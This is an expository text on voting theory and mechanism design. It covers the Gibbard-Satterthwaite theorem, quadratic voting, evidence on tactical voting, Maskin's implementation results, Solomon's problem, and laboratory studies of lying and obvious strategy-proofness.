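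### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to the ballots as cast, whether or not they are honest. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about when honesty is every voter's best strategy. Suppose a rule always uses the voters' rankings, and no element of chance, to pick one winner, and at least three options can win. If voters may have any ranking, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, which here means that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

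The proof starts with a property called *monotonicity*. Suppose x wins, and then one voter changes their ballot without moving any option from below x to above it. Under a strategy-proof rule, x must still win. If y won instead, the old ballot must have ranked x above y, or a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. The new ballot must rank y above x, or a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the old one. But then y has moved from below x to above it, which we ruled out.

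It follows that x can't win if everyone ranks y above it. If x did win, it would still win after every voter moved y to the top, because y was already above x. But some set of ballots makes y win, and by monotonicity y keeps winning when everyone moves it to the top, however they order the rest. Both x and y would then win with the same ballots, which is impossible. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the same link between strategy-proofness and monotonicity.

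Now say that a group can *block* y with x if y never wins when everyone in the group ranks x above it. We have just shown that the whole electorate can block any option with any other. Take a group with that power, split it into two parts, and suppose people vote as follows, with any other options lower down:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | x, y, z |
| The other part | y, z, x |
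| Everyone outside the group | z, x, y |

The whole group ranks y above z, so z loses. If x wins, it does so although only the first part of the group prefers it to z, so by monotonicity that part can always block z with x. If y wins, it does so although only the other part prefers it to x, so that part can likewise always block x with y. A few more arrangements of this kind show that whichever part has this power has it over every pair of options.

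One part therefore has all the power of the original group, and we can keep splitting it until one voter is left. That voter can block every option except their favourite, so they are a dictator. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) also works by shrinking a powerful group to one person.

The ballots in the table form a Condorcet cycle when the three sets of voters are similar in size, and the standard proofs of Arrow's theorem use the same pattern. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) relates blocking groups to the "decisive" groups in Arrow's proof. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), Vickrey had conjectured that a voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies independence and unanimity.

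Arrow's theorem can also be used to prove the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and every option can win under it. We can use the rule to build a group ranking. To rank two options x and y, we move them to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order of the two, and place the winner higher. Monotonicity makes this ranking satisfy independence. It also prevents cycles, because if we move three options to the top, the winner must beat each of the others. Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

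Arrow's theorem covers only rules that turn voters' rankings into a full ranking of the options. Gibbard's original result covers any procedure, whatever the ballots look like, so it also applies to rules based on scores.

### Why scores don't help

Suppose voters give each option a score from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. The A voters honestly give A 10, B 6 and C 0. The B voters give B 10, A 5 and C 0, and the C voters give C 10, B 6 and A 0. B wins with 700 points, against 525 for A and 350 for C.

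This rule satisfies independence in one sense, since changing C's scores doesn't change the totals of A and B. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses more than rankings. But if the A voters lower B's score to 0, B's total falls to 460 and A wins. If the C voters expect this and raise B to 10, B gets 600 and wins again.

With three options, nobody needs to score a worse option above a better one. But the best score for a voter's middle option depends on how other people vote, so scoring gives voters no dominant strategy, as Gibbard's theorem implies. It is also unclear what an honest 6 would be, since two people with the same feelings could use the scale differently.

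### Options on a line

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that much changes if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right or from a low budget to a high one, and preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that each person has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

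Our 100 voters fit this pattern with the options in the order A, B, C, because nobody ranks B last. If each voter names only their favourite and the rule picks the 50th from the left, it chooses B, the *median* position, because the first 40 favourites are A and the next 25 are B.

A voter who favours A is already counted as far left as possible, so they can't pull the result further left by lying. If they claim to favour B, nothing changes, and if enough A voters claim to favour C, the result moves to C, which is worse for them. For any voter, a false report on their own side of the median has no effect, and one on the other side can only move the result away from them, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Black also showed that the median position beats every other option in a majority comparison, or at least ties with it when the number of voters is even, so cycles can't occur.

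In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules in which voters name only their favourite position and every voter counts equally. Each rule amounts to taking the median of the real votes and some fixed votes added by the designer. Suppose A is the existing policy and the designer adds 66 votes at A and 33 at C. The median of the 199 votes is A unless at least 67 of the 100 real voters want to move away from it, so this is a two-thirds rule. In our example only 60 want to move, so A stays.

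This works only if preferences are single-peaked on a line that the designer knows. Some parents may want a high budget for public schools but prefer a low one to a medium one, because they would pay for a private school unless the public one was excellent. If enough people think this way, the median may lose a majority vote to another option, and majority preferences may form a cycle. An election with several separate issues also seldom fits on one line.

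### Two options, or a lottery

A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. But somebody has to choose the two options. A beats C by 65 to 35, but B beats both A and C. Whoever chooses the two options can therefore decide the result, and if the voters choose them, they have a reason to vote tactically at that stage.

A designer can also use *random dictatorship*, in which the organisers draw one ballot at random and choose the option at the top of it. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters do best to put their favourite first. But B, which beats each of the others head to head, would win only 25 per cent of the time. A would win 40 per cent of the time, and C, which 65 people rank last, would win 35 per cent.

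Gibbard proved in 1977 that letting a voting rule use chance adds few possibilities. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) states the result, every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which only one voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two options can win. If the rule must also never choose an option when everybody prefers another, the only rules left are those that pick a voter by lottery and choose that voter's favorite option.

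Dropping that last requirement gives a better result here. The organisers could pick two of the three options at random and hold a majority vote between them. B would then win two-thirds of the time, A one-third and C never. However, even if all 100 people ranked the options B, A, C, A would still win a third of the time, because the draw would leave B out.

### Quadratic voting

None of these rules takes account of how much people care. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue that majority rule gives too little weight to people with strong interests, and propose letting people buy votes from a public clearing house. Under this system, called *quadratic voting*, v votes cost v² dollars, so two votes cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins.

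Suppose our electorate is choosing only between A and B. The 40 A voters would each pay up to $300 to get A instead of B, and the other 60 would each pay up to $100 to get B. A is worth $12,000 in total to its supporters and B only $6,000, but B wins a majority vote.

Suppose everyone thinks that one more vote would raise their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. For an A voter, each extra vote is worth 2 per cent of $300, or $6. The third vote costs $5 and the fourth $7, so each A voter buys three. For each of the other voters, an extra vote is worth $2. The first costs $1 and the second $3, so they buy one each. A wins by 120 votes to 60.

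A voter who values winning at u, and thinks each extra vote raises their side's chance by p, buys votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth to them, which is pu. Since v votes cost v² in total, the next one costs about 2v, so they stop when 2v = pu, or v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to values, and the option with the larger total value wins.

Only a squared price makes people buy votes in proportion to the value they place on winning, because only then does the cost of one more vote rise by the same amount each time. At a flat price of $3 a vote, A voters would keep buying as long as their chance of winning kept rising, while the others would buy none. If v votes cost v⁴ dollars, someone with eight times the value would buy only twice as many votes. Quadratic funding uses a similar formula to divide up money rather than to decide between two options.

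Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, tested this reasoning in a full model. Each person knows their own value and the distribution from which all values are independently drawn, which has an upper and lower limit. To simplify the mathematics, the outcome shifts gradually instead of jumping when the vote is nearly tied. They proved that the expected loss of value shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes.

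They also found that p is not the same for everyone. Suppose most people favour one side and 10,000 of them buy a thousandth of a vote each. Together they get 10 votes for one cent. A single opponent could overturn the result by buying just over 10 votes for about $100. In equilibrium, the majority buys enough votes that overturning the result is worthwhile only for someone whose opposing interest is almost as strong as possible. The chance that such a person exists is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the loss shrinks towards zero as that number grows.

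Quadratic voting isn't strategy-proof, since the best number of votes depends on how close one expects the result to be. There are also three practical objections:

**Wealth.** A rich person may pay more for votes than a poorer person who feels just as strongly, and the theorem counts only dollars. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, describe a version in which people buy votes with "voice credits" instead. RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, explains in *Quadratic Voting* that each person gets a fixed number of credits to divide between issues. With 100 credits, someone could buy ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. This removes the advantage of wealth, but it measures only how much a person cares about each issue compared with the others. Someone who cares little about any of them still has 100 credits to spend. The 2014 proof concerns money and doesn't carry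 over to credits.

**Turnout.** In a large election, the typical purchase is too small to be worth the trouble. In the example with 10,000 voters, each would spend a ten-thousandth of a cent. If only people with strong feelings took part, the votes would no longer reflect total value. Supporters can answer that people already vote in ordinary elections they have almost no chance of deciding. According to the 2018 paper, the squared price still works if people's desire to cast votes is proportional to their stake in the result. That may be roughly true, but there is no obvious reason why it would hold for people who vote from a sense of duty.

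**Coordination.** If the 60 B supporters agreed to buy three votes each, they would win by 180 to 120. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because the two extra votes cost $8 and are worth only $4 to the buyer. The temptation is much weaker in a close-knit group, and it disappears if one person controls several accounts, a problem related to vote buying and false identities. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Weyl showed in 2017 that the method is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud.

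### How often voters misreport under plurality

The best recent evidence on plurality voting comes from surveys of the 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024 British general elections, which Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026) used in *From strategic voters to strategic options*. People rated how much they liked each party from 0 to 10 and how likely it was to win locally from 0 to 100. A party counted as a tactical option if it wasn't the person's favourite but was better placed to beat a party they liked less.

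Of the 68,763 people who reported a vote, 10.9 per cent had voted for a tactical option. The share rose from 6.5 per cent in 2015 to 14.7 per cent in 2024. Only 28 per cent of people had a tactical option, and 39 per cent of those took it. Nearly half of the tactical voters preferred the Greens. Earlier researchers usually looked only at the three leading parties in each constituency, which would have cut the estimate to 5.7 per cent.

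The higher figure may include people who weren't thinking tactically. Only 36 per cent of those who chose a tactical option, or about 4 per cent of all voters, said they really preferred another party that couldn't win. Many of the others said they chose the "best party", which could mean that they regarded only parties with a chance of winning as serious choices, or that the liking scores missed something.

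Even a modest amount of tactical voting can matter in close contests. In the 2024 UK election, Labour won 411 seats, up from 202, although its share of the vote rose by only 1.6 percentage points. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, attribute this partly to tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats in seats that voters thought were close. They also cite the split of the right-wing vote between the Conservatives and Reform UK, and Labour's large gains in Scotland.

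### How often they misreport on ranked ballots

Campaigners for instant-runoff voting often claim that it makes tactical voting unnecessary. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki tested this claim with 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters, as they summarise in JOP Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* They calculated how much each voter could expect to gain by voting tactically under each rule, given some uncertainty about the result.

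The average gain from tactical voting was about five times larger under plurality than under instant-runoff voting, and the gap grew when voters were less certain or more of them voted tactically. But when voters could predict the result well and everyone else was honest, more people could gain under instant-runoff voting, though each gained less. Our C voters could gain this way, since it takes only six of them to change the result, but they need to know that B would beat A but C would not.

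Real elections with ranked ballots seldom call for complicated campaign tactics. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines 106 such elections in New York City and Alaska and calculates how a candidate could best use extra ballots. In 95, the best plan was always to have the extra voters rank that candidate first. In the other 11, all in New York, a candidate would sometimes have done better by supporting a rival to change the order of elimination. These calculations concern campaigns, so they don't show whether voters ranked honestly.

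Australia has used instant-runoff voting for its parliament since 1918, and some of its contests resemble our example. The Tally Room's *Does tactical voting happen in Australia?* describes safe seats of the conservative Coalition where a centrist independent could win in the final count but Labor or the Greens could not. Left-leaning voters therefore have a reason to put the independent first, just as the C voters have a reason to put B first.

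In 2022 such independents, known as Teals, won six safe Liberal seats. Cameron, McAllister and colleagues surveyed 2,508 voters and concluded that most Teal voters were tactical Labor and Greens supporters (*The 2022 Australian Federal Election*, 2022). Fewer than one in five Teal voters had voted for the Coalition before. Cameron, McAllister and colleagues later found that about half of those who voted for an independent in 2025 had voted for Labor or the Greens in 2022 (*The 2025 Australian Federal Election*, 2025). Both findings rest at least partly on past votes, and some of these people may have come to like the independent best. The surveys therefore make tactical voting on ranked ballots plausible, but they don't give a national rate to compare with Britain's 11 per cent.

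Experimenters can control people's true preferences by paying them according to who wins. Dellis and Kröger paid 104 people $40, $30, $20 or $10 depending on the winner. Each person voted alongside three computerised voters, whose ballots they could see in advance, in six set-ups, under both instant-runoff voting and the Borda count. Everyone first had to pass a test on the rules.

| Share of ballots, first attempts | Instant-runoff | Borda count |
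|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest ballot | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Top two options swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |

The categories overlap, because an honest or swapped ballot was sometimes the best one. Instant-runoff voting made tactical voting harder. Subjects cast the ballots that were best in one set-up almost as often in set-ups where those ballots weren't the best, which suggests that many of those who cast the best ballot did so by luck. But most of the people who couldn't work out the best ballot didn't vote honestly. Most often, they moved their second choice above their first, as if they were voting tactically under plurality.

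A public election differs from this experiment in many ways, mainly in that nobody sees the other ballots beforehand and one vote almost never decides the result. But the subjects had much better information than real voters and still missed easy opportunities. In the three set-ups where an honest ballot was best under instant-runoff voting, only 22 to 26 per cent of them cast one.

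## Ruling out equilibria in which participants lie

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but the auction also has equilibria in which people lie. Suppose Ana values an item at 100 and Ben values it at 80. If Ben bids 200 and Ana bids 0, Ben wins and pays nothing. Ana could win only by bidding more than 200, and she would then pay 200 for something worth 100 to her. Ben can't do better than getting the item for free. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, yet the item goes to the person who values it less and the seller earns nothing.

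Ana has little reason to bid 0, since an honest bid would cost her nothing and would win if Ben bid less. Ben also takes a risk, because he would lose 70 if she bid 150. Still, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many strategy-proof mechanisms have several equilibria, some with the wrong outcome. They add that very few subjects report their true values in experiments with some of these mechanisms, including second-price auctions.

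Bidders are more tempted by bad equilibria when a seller offers many units at a single price. Suppose Ana and Ben each want all 100 units for sale, each unit is worth 10 to them, and everyone pays the highest losing bid. Each bids 9 for 50 units and 0 for the rest, so they split the units, pay nothing, and gain 500 each. To win even one more unit, Ana would have to outbid Ben's 9, which would raise the price of all her units to 9. Even if she won all 100, she would gain only 100. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Robert Wilson found equilibria of this kind in 1979, and Klemperer thinks they have plagued Britain's electricity market.

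### Full implementation

A mechanism *fully implements* a goal if, whatever the participants' preferences, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the goal allows. The revelation principle doesn't guarantee this, because it ensures only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there may be others.

Much of the theory assumes that the participants know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. A homeowner and a builder, for example, may both know how good the work was without being able to prove it in court. The designer could ask everyone to report everybody's preferences, choose the outcome intended for those preferences if the reports agree, and impose something terrible on everyone if they don't. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is everyone telling the same lie, because anyone who deviates alone triggers the terrible outcome.

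Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, doubt that participants will settle on the truth simply because it is the obvious thing to report, since all the participants may prefer an equilibrium in which they lie. For example, a manager may want a team to work hard, while the team prefers an equilibrium in which everyone shirks.

### Maskin's condition

In 1977 Maskin found that every fully implementable goal must satisfy a condition called *monotonicity*. Suppose the goal allows outcome x, and people's preferences then change, but everyone who liked x at least as much as some other outcome still does. Monotonicity requires the goal still to allow x. This is the same property used in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, applied here to people's true preferences instead of their ballots.

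The condition is necessary because the equilibrium messages that lead to x under the old preferences are still an equilibrium after the change, and still lead to x. Each person could reach certain other outcomes by changing only their own message, but they liked none of those better than x before the change, and they still don't. So if the goal no longer allows x, the mechanism has a bad equilibrium.

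Plurality voting fails the condition. In the earlier example, A wins with 40 of the 100 votes. B would win by 60 to 40 if the 35 people who rank the options C, B, A came to prefer B to C, even though A would not have fallen in anyone's ranking.

Charging people according to what a project is worth to them also violates monotonicity. If a bridge becomes more valuable to Ana, "build it and charge Ana 40" does not become worse for her compared with any other outcome. Monotonicity therefore requires the goal to keep allowing that outcome, but charging by value would raise her charge.

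Suppose voters may rank three or more options in any order. A monotonic goal that always selects one winner, and selects any option that everyone ranks first, must then be dictatorial. Designers can avoid this by letting the goal allow several outcomes, such as all the efficient ones, or by accepting a tiny chance of a wrong outcome. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) explains that the second approach can achieve almost any goal based on how people rank outcomes, a result that Hitoshi Matsushima discovered independently of Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen.

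### Maskin's mechanism

Maskin also proved a near-converse. With three or more participants, any monotonic goal can be fully implemented if it also satisfies *no veto power*, which means that it allows any outcome that all participants, or all but one, like best. This condition always holds when there is money to divide, because no two people then have the same favourite outcome.

Serrano presents a proof by Rafael Repullo that uses a mechanism in which each participant submits a description of everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number.

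1. If everyone submits the same description and outcome with the number 0, and the goal allows that outcome under those preferences, it goes ahead.
2. If exactly one person departs from such a consensus, that person gets the outcome they named only if, by the others' description, they like it no better than the consensus outcome. Otherwise the consensus outcome goes ahead.
3. In all other cases, the person who named the highest number gets the outcome they named, and a fixed order breaks ties.

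The bridge costs 90, and Ana values it at 55, Ben at 40 and Chloe at 10. The goal is to build it whenever the values add up to at least 90, and to charge everyone 30. If all three submit the truth, the bridge is built. Chloe would rather stop it, but the others' description already shows that preference, so her request is denied under rule 2.

Suppose all three claim that Ben's value is only 20. The total is then 85, so the town doesn't build the bridge. Ben can instead request "build the bridge and charge Ben 35". He would lose 15 if his value were 20, so rule 2 grants the request. His true value is 40, so he gains 5, and the lie is not an equilibrium. Monotonicity guarantees that whenever a shared lie leads to an outcome the goal doesn't allow, at least one person can gain by departing from it in this way.

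Under Rule 3, when people disagree, everyone except perhaps a single dissenter could get their favourite outcome by naming a higher number. A disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if all but perhaps one of them already have their favourite, and the no-veto-power condition then ensures that the goal allows that outcome.

Many economists have criticised the contest to name the highest number as unnatural. There is no highest whole number, so people who disagree have no best reply to one another, and it is hard to imagine a town council settling a dispute this way. Serrano answers that the contest is only a way to prove which goals are possible, and that designers can build more realistic mechanisms for particular cases. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but designers still have to find usable rules.

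### Solomon's problem

In the Bible, two women claim the same child, and King Solomon has to find out which one is the mother. Both women know the answer. The table gives their preferences in Serrano's version, where the women are named Ana and Chloe.

| Ranking, best to worst | If Ana is the mother | If Chloe is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana gets the child; Chloe gets it; Solomon cuts it in half; all die | Ana gets the child; Solomon cuts it in half; Chloe gets it; all die |
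| Chloe | Chloe gets the child; Solomon cuts it in half; Ana gets it; all die | Chloe gets the child; Ana gets it; Solomon cuts it in half; all die |

Solomon's goal of giving the child to its mother fails monotonicity. "Ana gets the child" is Ana's favourite outcome in both columns, and Chloe ranks it higher in the second than in the first. Since this outcome has not fallen in either woman's ranking, monotonicity requires that Ana still get the child when Chloe is the mother. So no mechanism limited to these four outcomes can achieve Solomon's goal in every equilibrium.

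Solomon succeeded by breaking his own rules. He had threatened to cut the child in half if the women disagreed, but when the mother gave up her claim to save it, he gave the child to her. Serrano remarks that if the other woman had known he would do this, she would probably have started to cry as well.

The usual solution uses payments and has the women act in turn. Suppose the child is worth 100 to its mother and 40 to the other woman, and Solomon knows these values but not which woman is the mother.

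1. Ana says whether the child is hers. If she says no, Chloe gets it.
2. If Ana claims the child, Chloe can accept the claim, and Ana gets it.
3. If Chloe disputes the claim, Chloe gets the child but pays Solomon 70, and Ana pays a fine of 5.

If Chloe is the mother, she gains 30 by disputing a false claim, so she will dispute it. Ana foresees this and doesn't claim the child. If Ana is the mother, Chloe would lose 30 by disputing, so Ana can safely claim the child. In both cases the mother gets the child and nobody pays anything.

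Payments alone would not rule out lying. When Ana is the mother, Chloe could threaten to dispute any claim, and Ana's best reply would be to give up the child and avoid the fine. Chloe would never have to carry out the threat, so this too is an equilibrium. But if Ana did claim the child, Chloe would lose 30 by disputing the claim and nothing by backing down, so she would back down. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such empty threats by requiring each person's plan to be their best choice at every stage, including stages they don't expect to reach.

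Sabourian credits Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma with first analysing the problem formally in 1989, as one of awarding a prize to the person who values it most. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, apply the idea to blockchains, where outsiders can see a pending claim to a payment and try to claim it first. Their mechanism also relies on subgame perfection and needs only the claimants' rankings. It uses the threat of taking the payment away from all claimants, together with the rightful owner's preferences about who else might get it.

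Moore and Repullo proved in 1988 that staged mechanisms can reach almost any goal when there is money or another divisible private good, even if the goal isn't monotonic. Three stages are enough, and the result often holds with only two participants. Moore and Repullo admit that their mechanisms for the general result are far from simple.

### Staged mechanisms in the laboratory

Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, but no court can verify it. They want a price of 35 in the first case and 10 in the second. This goal isn't monotonic, because when the value rises from 20 to 70, they stop wanting a sale at 10 even though it hasn't become worse for either side compared with any other outcome.

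Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a solution that works in stages. The buyer announces "high" or "low", and the price follows from the announcement unless the seller challenges it. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and can then buy the good at a new price, 25 after "low" or 75 after "high". If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the good.

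| When the good is worth 70 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high", no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer says "high", seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer says "low", seller challenges, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| Buyer says "low", seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

A buyer who falsely reports a low value does better to accept the new price of 25 than to refuse it, so the seller should challenge the lie. The buyer should therefore tell the truth. A buyer who honestly reports a low value of 20 would refuse to pay 25, so the seller should not challenge that report.

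The later stages went almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged over 90 per cent of lies and under 5 per cent of honest announcements, and buyers who had lied accepted the new price over 90 per cent of the time. Yet buyers with a high-value good lied more than 30 per cent of the time. Many feared that the seller would challenge them even if they were honest, in which case they would lose 25, whereas a liar who accepted the new price would still gain 20. Given how often sellers actually challenged, honest buyers earned at least 32 on average and liars at most about 24.

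Most buyers who told the truth believed that lying would pay better, so they seem to have been honest because they preferred to be. When sellers could no longer challenge a "high" announcement, lying fell sharply, which supports the explanation that buyers lied out of fear.

The mechanism also depends on both sides knowing the value for certain. When each side received a separate signal that was correct only 90 or 95 per cent of the time, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and didn't decline with experience. Lying was as common with signals that were 99 per cent accurate as with those that were 95 per cent accurate. With imperfect signals, lies were common even without challenges to "high".

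In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), revenge caused a different failure. Sellers could work to raise the good's value, and buyers could understate that value by a little. Suppose a buyer claims that a good worth 120 is worth only 100, and the seller challenges the claim. The buyer is fined and can then buy the good for 105. Refusing costs the buyer only 15 more, but it costs the seller the sale and a fine. Buyers in the experiment refused about 80 per cent of these new offers. Sellers expected this and seldom challenged small lies, so buyers kept telling them.

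Most pairs opted out of the mechanism when they could. Only 35 per cent kept it when the incentives for honesty were stronger, and only 36 per cent when the fines were smaller. Aghion and colleagues had deliberately made revenge expensive, so a buyer who lied and then refused the new price gave up 45.

The published version of the revenge study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In an online appendix, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening prove that a strong enough taste for revenge can defeat any mechanism of this three-stage type if the price is meant to vary with the value. But they also use that taste in a new design, which makes sellers feel wronged exactly when they ought to challenge. The design achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

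### Making a lie look like a lie

Designers can also use people's reluctance to lie. Brown, Park and Velez tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), using a problem that Repullo described in 1985. In it, an employer has two workers, each a beginner or an expert, and wants to pay experts more. If only one is an expert, that person should do all the delicate work. Otherwise, the two should share the tasks.

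The employer asks both workers for their type and assigns work and pay accordingly. An expert does best by being honest. A beginner earns $2 if the other worker claims to be a beginner and $4 if the other claims to be an expert, whether or not the beginner lies. But a beginner who claims to be an expert raises the other worker's payoff by $2. Two beginners therefore earn $2 each if both are honest and $4 each if both lie. Honesty and lying are both dominant strategies for a beginner, so the workers can collude without any agreement.

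Repullo showed that the employer can't remove this equilibrium by changing the rules. If a mechanism has an equilibrium that achieves the employer's goal whatever the workers know about each other, it also has an equilibrium with the collusive outcome.

The experiment had 159 subjects in 14 sessions in 2021. In each round, a third subject played the employer, who made no choices and earned $5, $3 or $1 depending on whether the mechanism identified both workers correctly, one or neither. Each session used one of four versions. In the *direct* mechanism, workers could only claim to be a beginner or an expert. The *extended* mechanism also let them decline to answer, and lying cost a beginner $2 if the other worker declined, so lying was no longer a dominant strategy. Workers typed a sentence such as "I am an expert" in the versions with explicit labels and a neutral label such as "Option B"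 in the others.

| Version | Beginners who chose the honest option | Change in collusive outcome, in percentage points | Change in employer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, neutral labels | 20% | (baseline) | (baseline, $3.27) |
| Direct, explicit labels | 65% | −39 | +$0.90 |
| Extended, neutral labels | 27% | −11 (not significant) | +$0.29 |
| Extended, explicit labels | 51% | −38 | +$0.77 |

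In the baseline version, both workers chose the "expert" option 60.8 per cent of the time, including pairs who really were experts. Explicit labels reduced the collusive outcome by 38 to 39 percentage points. The two workers together lost slightly more than the employer gained, $1.01 a round in the direct mechanism and $0.89 in the extended one. The option to decline reduced collusion much less, probably because workers chose it less than 5 per cent of the time. A beginner's lie therefore cost less than 10 cents on average, far less than the workers could gain by colluding.

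The large effect of a few words fits other research. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 90 papers in which people who could lie undetected for money gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained. But subjects in their own experiment were playing for a few dollars, and lying did not directly raise the liar's payoff. Even so, about a third of beginners lied in the version where labels worked best. Labels also can't help when a message is neither true nor false. For example, Ana's bid of 0 in the second-price auction is a lie only if the auctioneer has asked her what the item is worth to her.

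## Checking whether participants see that honesty pays

The workers who falsely claimed to be experts did better when both lied. People also misreport in strategy-proof mechanisms, where a lie can't help them whatever the others do. If enough people misreport, the mechanism may not produce the intended outcome. A designer therefore needs to find out how many people will misreport, and why, before using the mechanism to assign real places or contracts.

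### Two auctions that should give the same price

A bidder who values an item at 80 should bid 80 in a sealed second-price auction and stay in an ascending auction until the price reaches 80. In 1987 Kagel, Harstad and Levin tested whether people do both. They told each subject how much a prize was worth to them and paid the winner that amount minus the price. Because the experimenters knew these values, they could see who bid honestly, which is rarely possible in a real auction.

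If everybody bids honestly, the price equals the second-highest value. Li reports that 76 per cent of the ascending auctions closed within one step of that price, compared with at most 20 per cent of the sealed ones. Prices in the sealed auctions stayed far from that price even though subjects played the format 30 times in a row.

The 1987 comparison had only two groups in each format. In 2015 Li ran a larger version with 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Each subject's value was a random amount between $10 and $110, the same for everyone in the group, plus a private amount of up to $20. Ascending auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed ones to close within $2 of the predicted price.

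Students may have already known ascending auctions, so Li added an unfamiliar rule to both formats. The winner had to beat the runner-up by a random margin of up to $3 that nobody knew in advance. The gap was still 28 points.

Another comparison was between two ways of giving four prizes, worth between $0 and $1.25, to four players in a random order of priority. In one, the players submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each player in turn the highest-ranked remaining prize on their list. In the other, the players took turns picking a prize themselves. Li later repeated this comparison with 404 new subjects, who played once for prizes 12 times as large.

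| What Li measured | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in price, rounds 6 to 10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| The same, with the random margin | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize games with a wrong result, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Prize games with a wrong result, one round with larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

These errors are large compared with the roughly $4 that an honest winner in the standard auctions could expect to gain. In the prize games, the most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first, much as Dellis and Kröger's voters moved their second choice to the top.

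### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li's explanation is that honesty is easy to recognise as the best strategy in some mechanisms and hard in others. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where an honest strategy and a departure from it first require different actions, the worst result that honesty could lead to is at least as good as the best result that the departure could lead to.

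Honest bidding passes the test at every price in an ascending auction. Suppose Ben values an item at 80 and the price is 60. If he plans to stay until 80, at worst he loses and gains nothing, which is also what he gets if he quits now. Once the price passes 80, quitting gains him nothing, and staying can't gain him more because he could only win at a loss.

In a sealed second-price auction, Ben never gains more by bidding 105 than by bidding 80, because whenever a bid of 105 wins at a price below 80, a bid of 80 wins at the same price. To see this, he has to go through his rivals' possible bids one case at a time, which psychologists and economists call *contingent reasoning*. If he instead compares the worst result of bidding 80 with the best result of bidding 105, the false bid looks better, since the first is a gain of nothing and the second is winning for almost nothing and gaining nearly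 80.

Suppose a person knows every result that each plan might bring but can't work out which result of one plan goes with which result of another. Li proved that the strategies this person can recognise as dominant are exactly the obviously dominant ones.

Picking prizes in turn passes the test because each player takes the best one left. Submitting ranked lists does not pass, because an honest player may end up with the third-best prize, while a player who ranks the second-best first may get the second-best.

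Li showed that when each participant either wins or doesn't, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a *personal-clock auction*. In such an auction, each participant chooses between a fixed fallback, such as leaving with nothing, and an alternative whose price only gets worse for them. The descending offers to television stations in the incentive auction had this form.

### Where the test can't be met, and where it isn't enough

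Many useful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved this for stable matching in general, with exceptions such as when all colleges rank applicants by the same exam score.

Li's proof for top trading cycles is short. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have rooms A, B and C respectively, and each prefers both of the others' rooms to their own. One of them must be the first to face a real choice. Suppose it is Ana, and she prefers B to C.

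If Ana honestly says she wants room B most, Ben and Chloe may want each other's rooms and swap, leaving Ana with A, her last choice. If she falsely says she wants C most, Chloe may want A, and Ana gets C. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying. The same problem arises if Ben or Chloe goes first.

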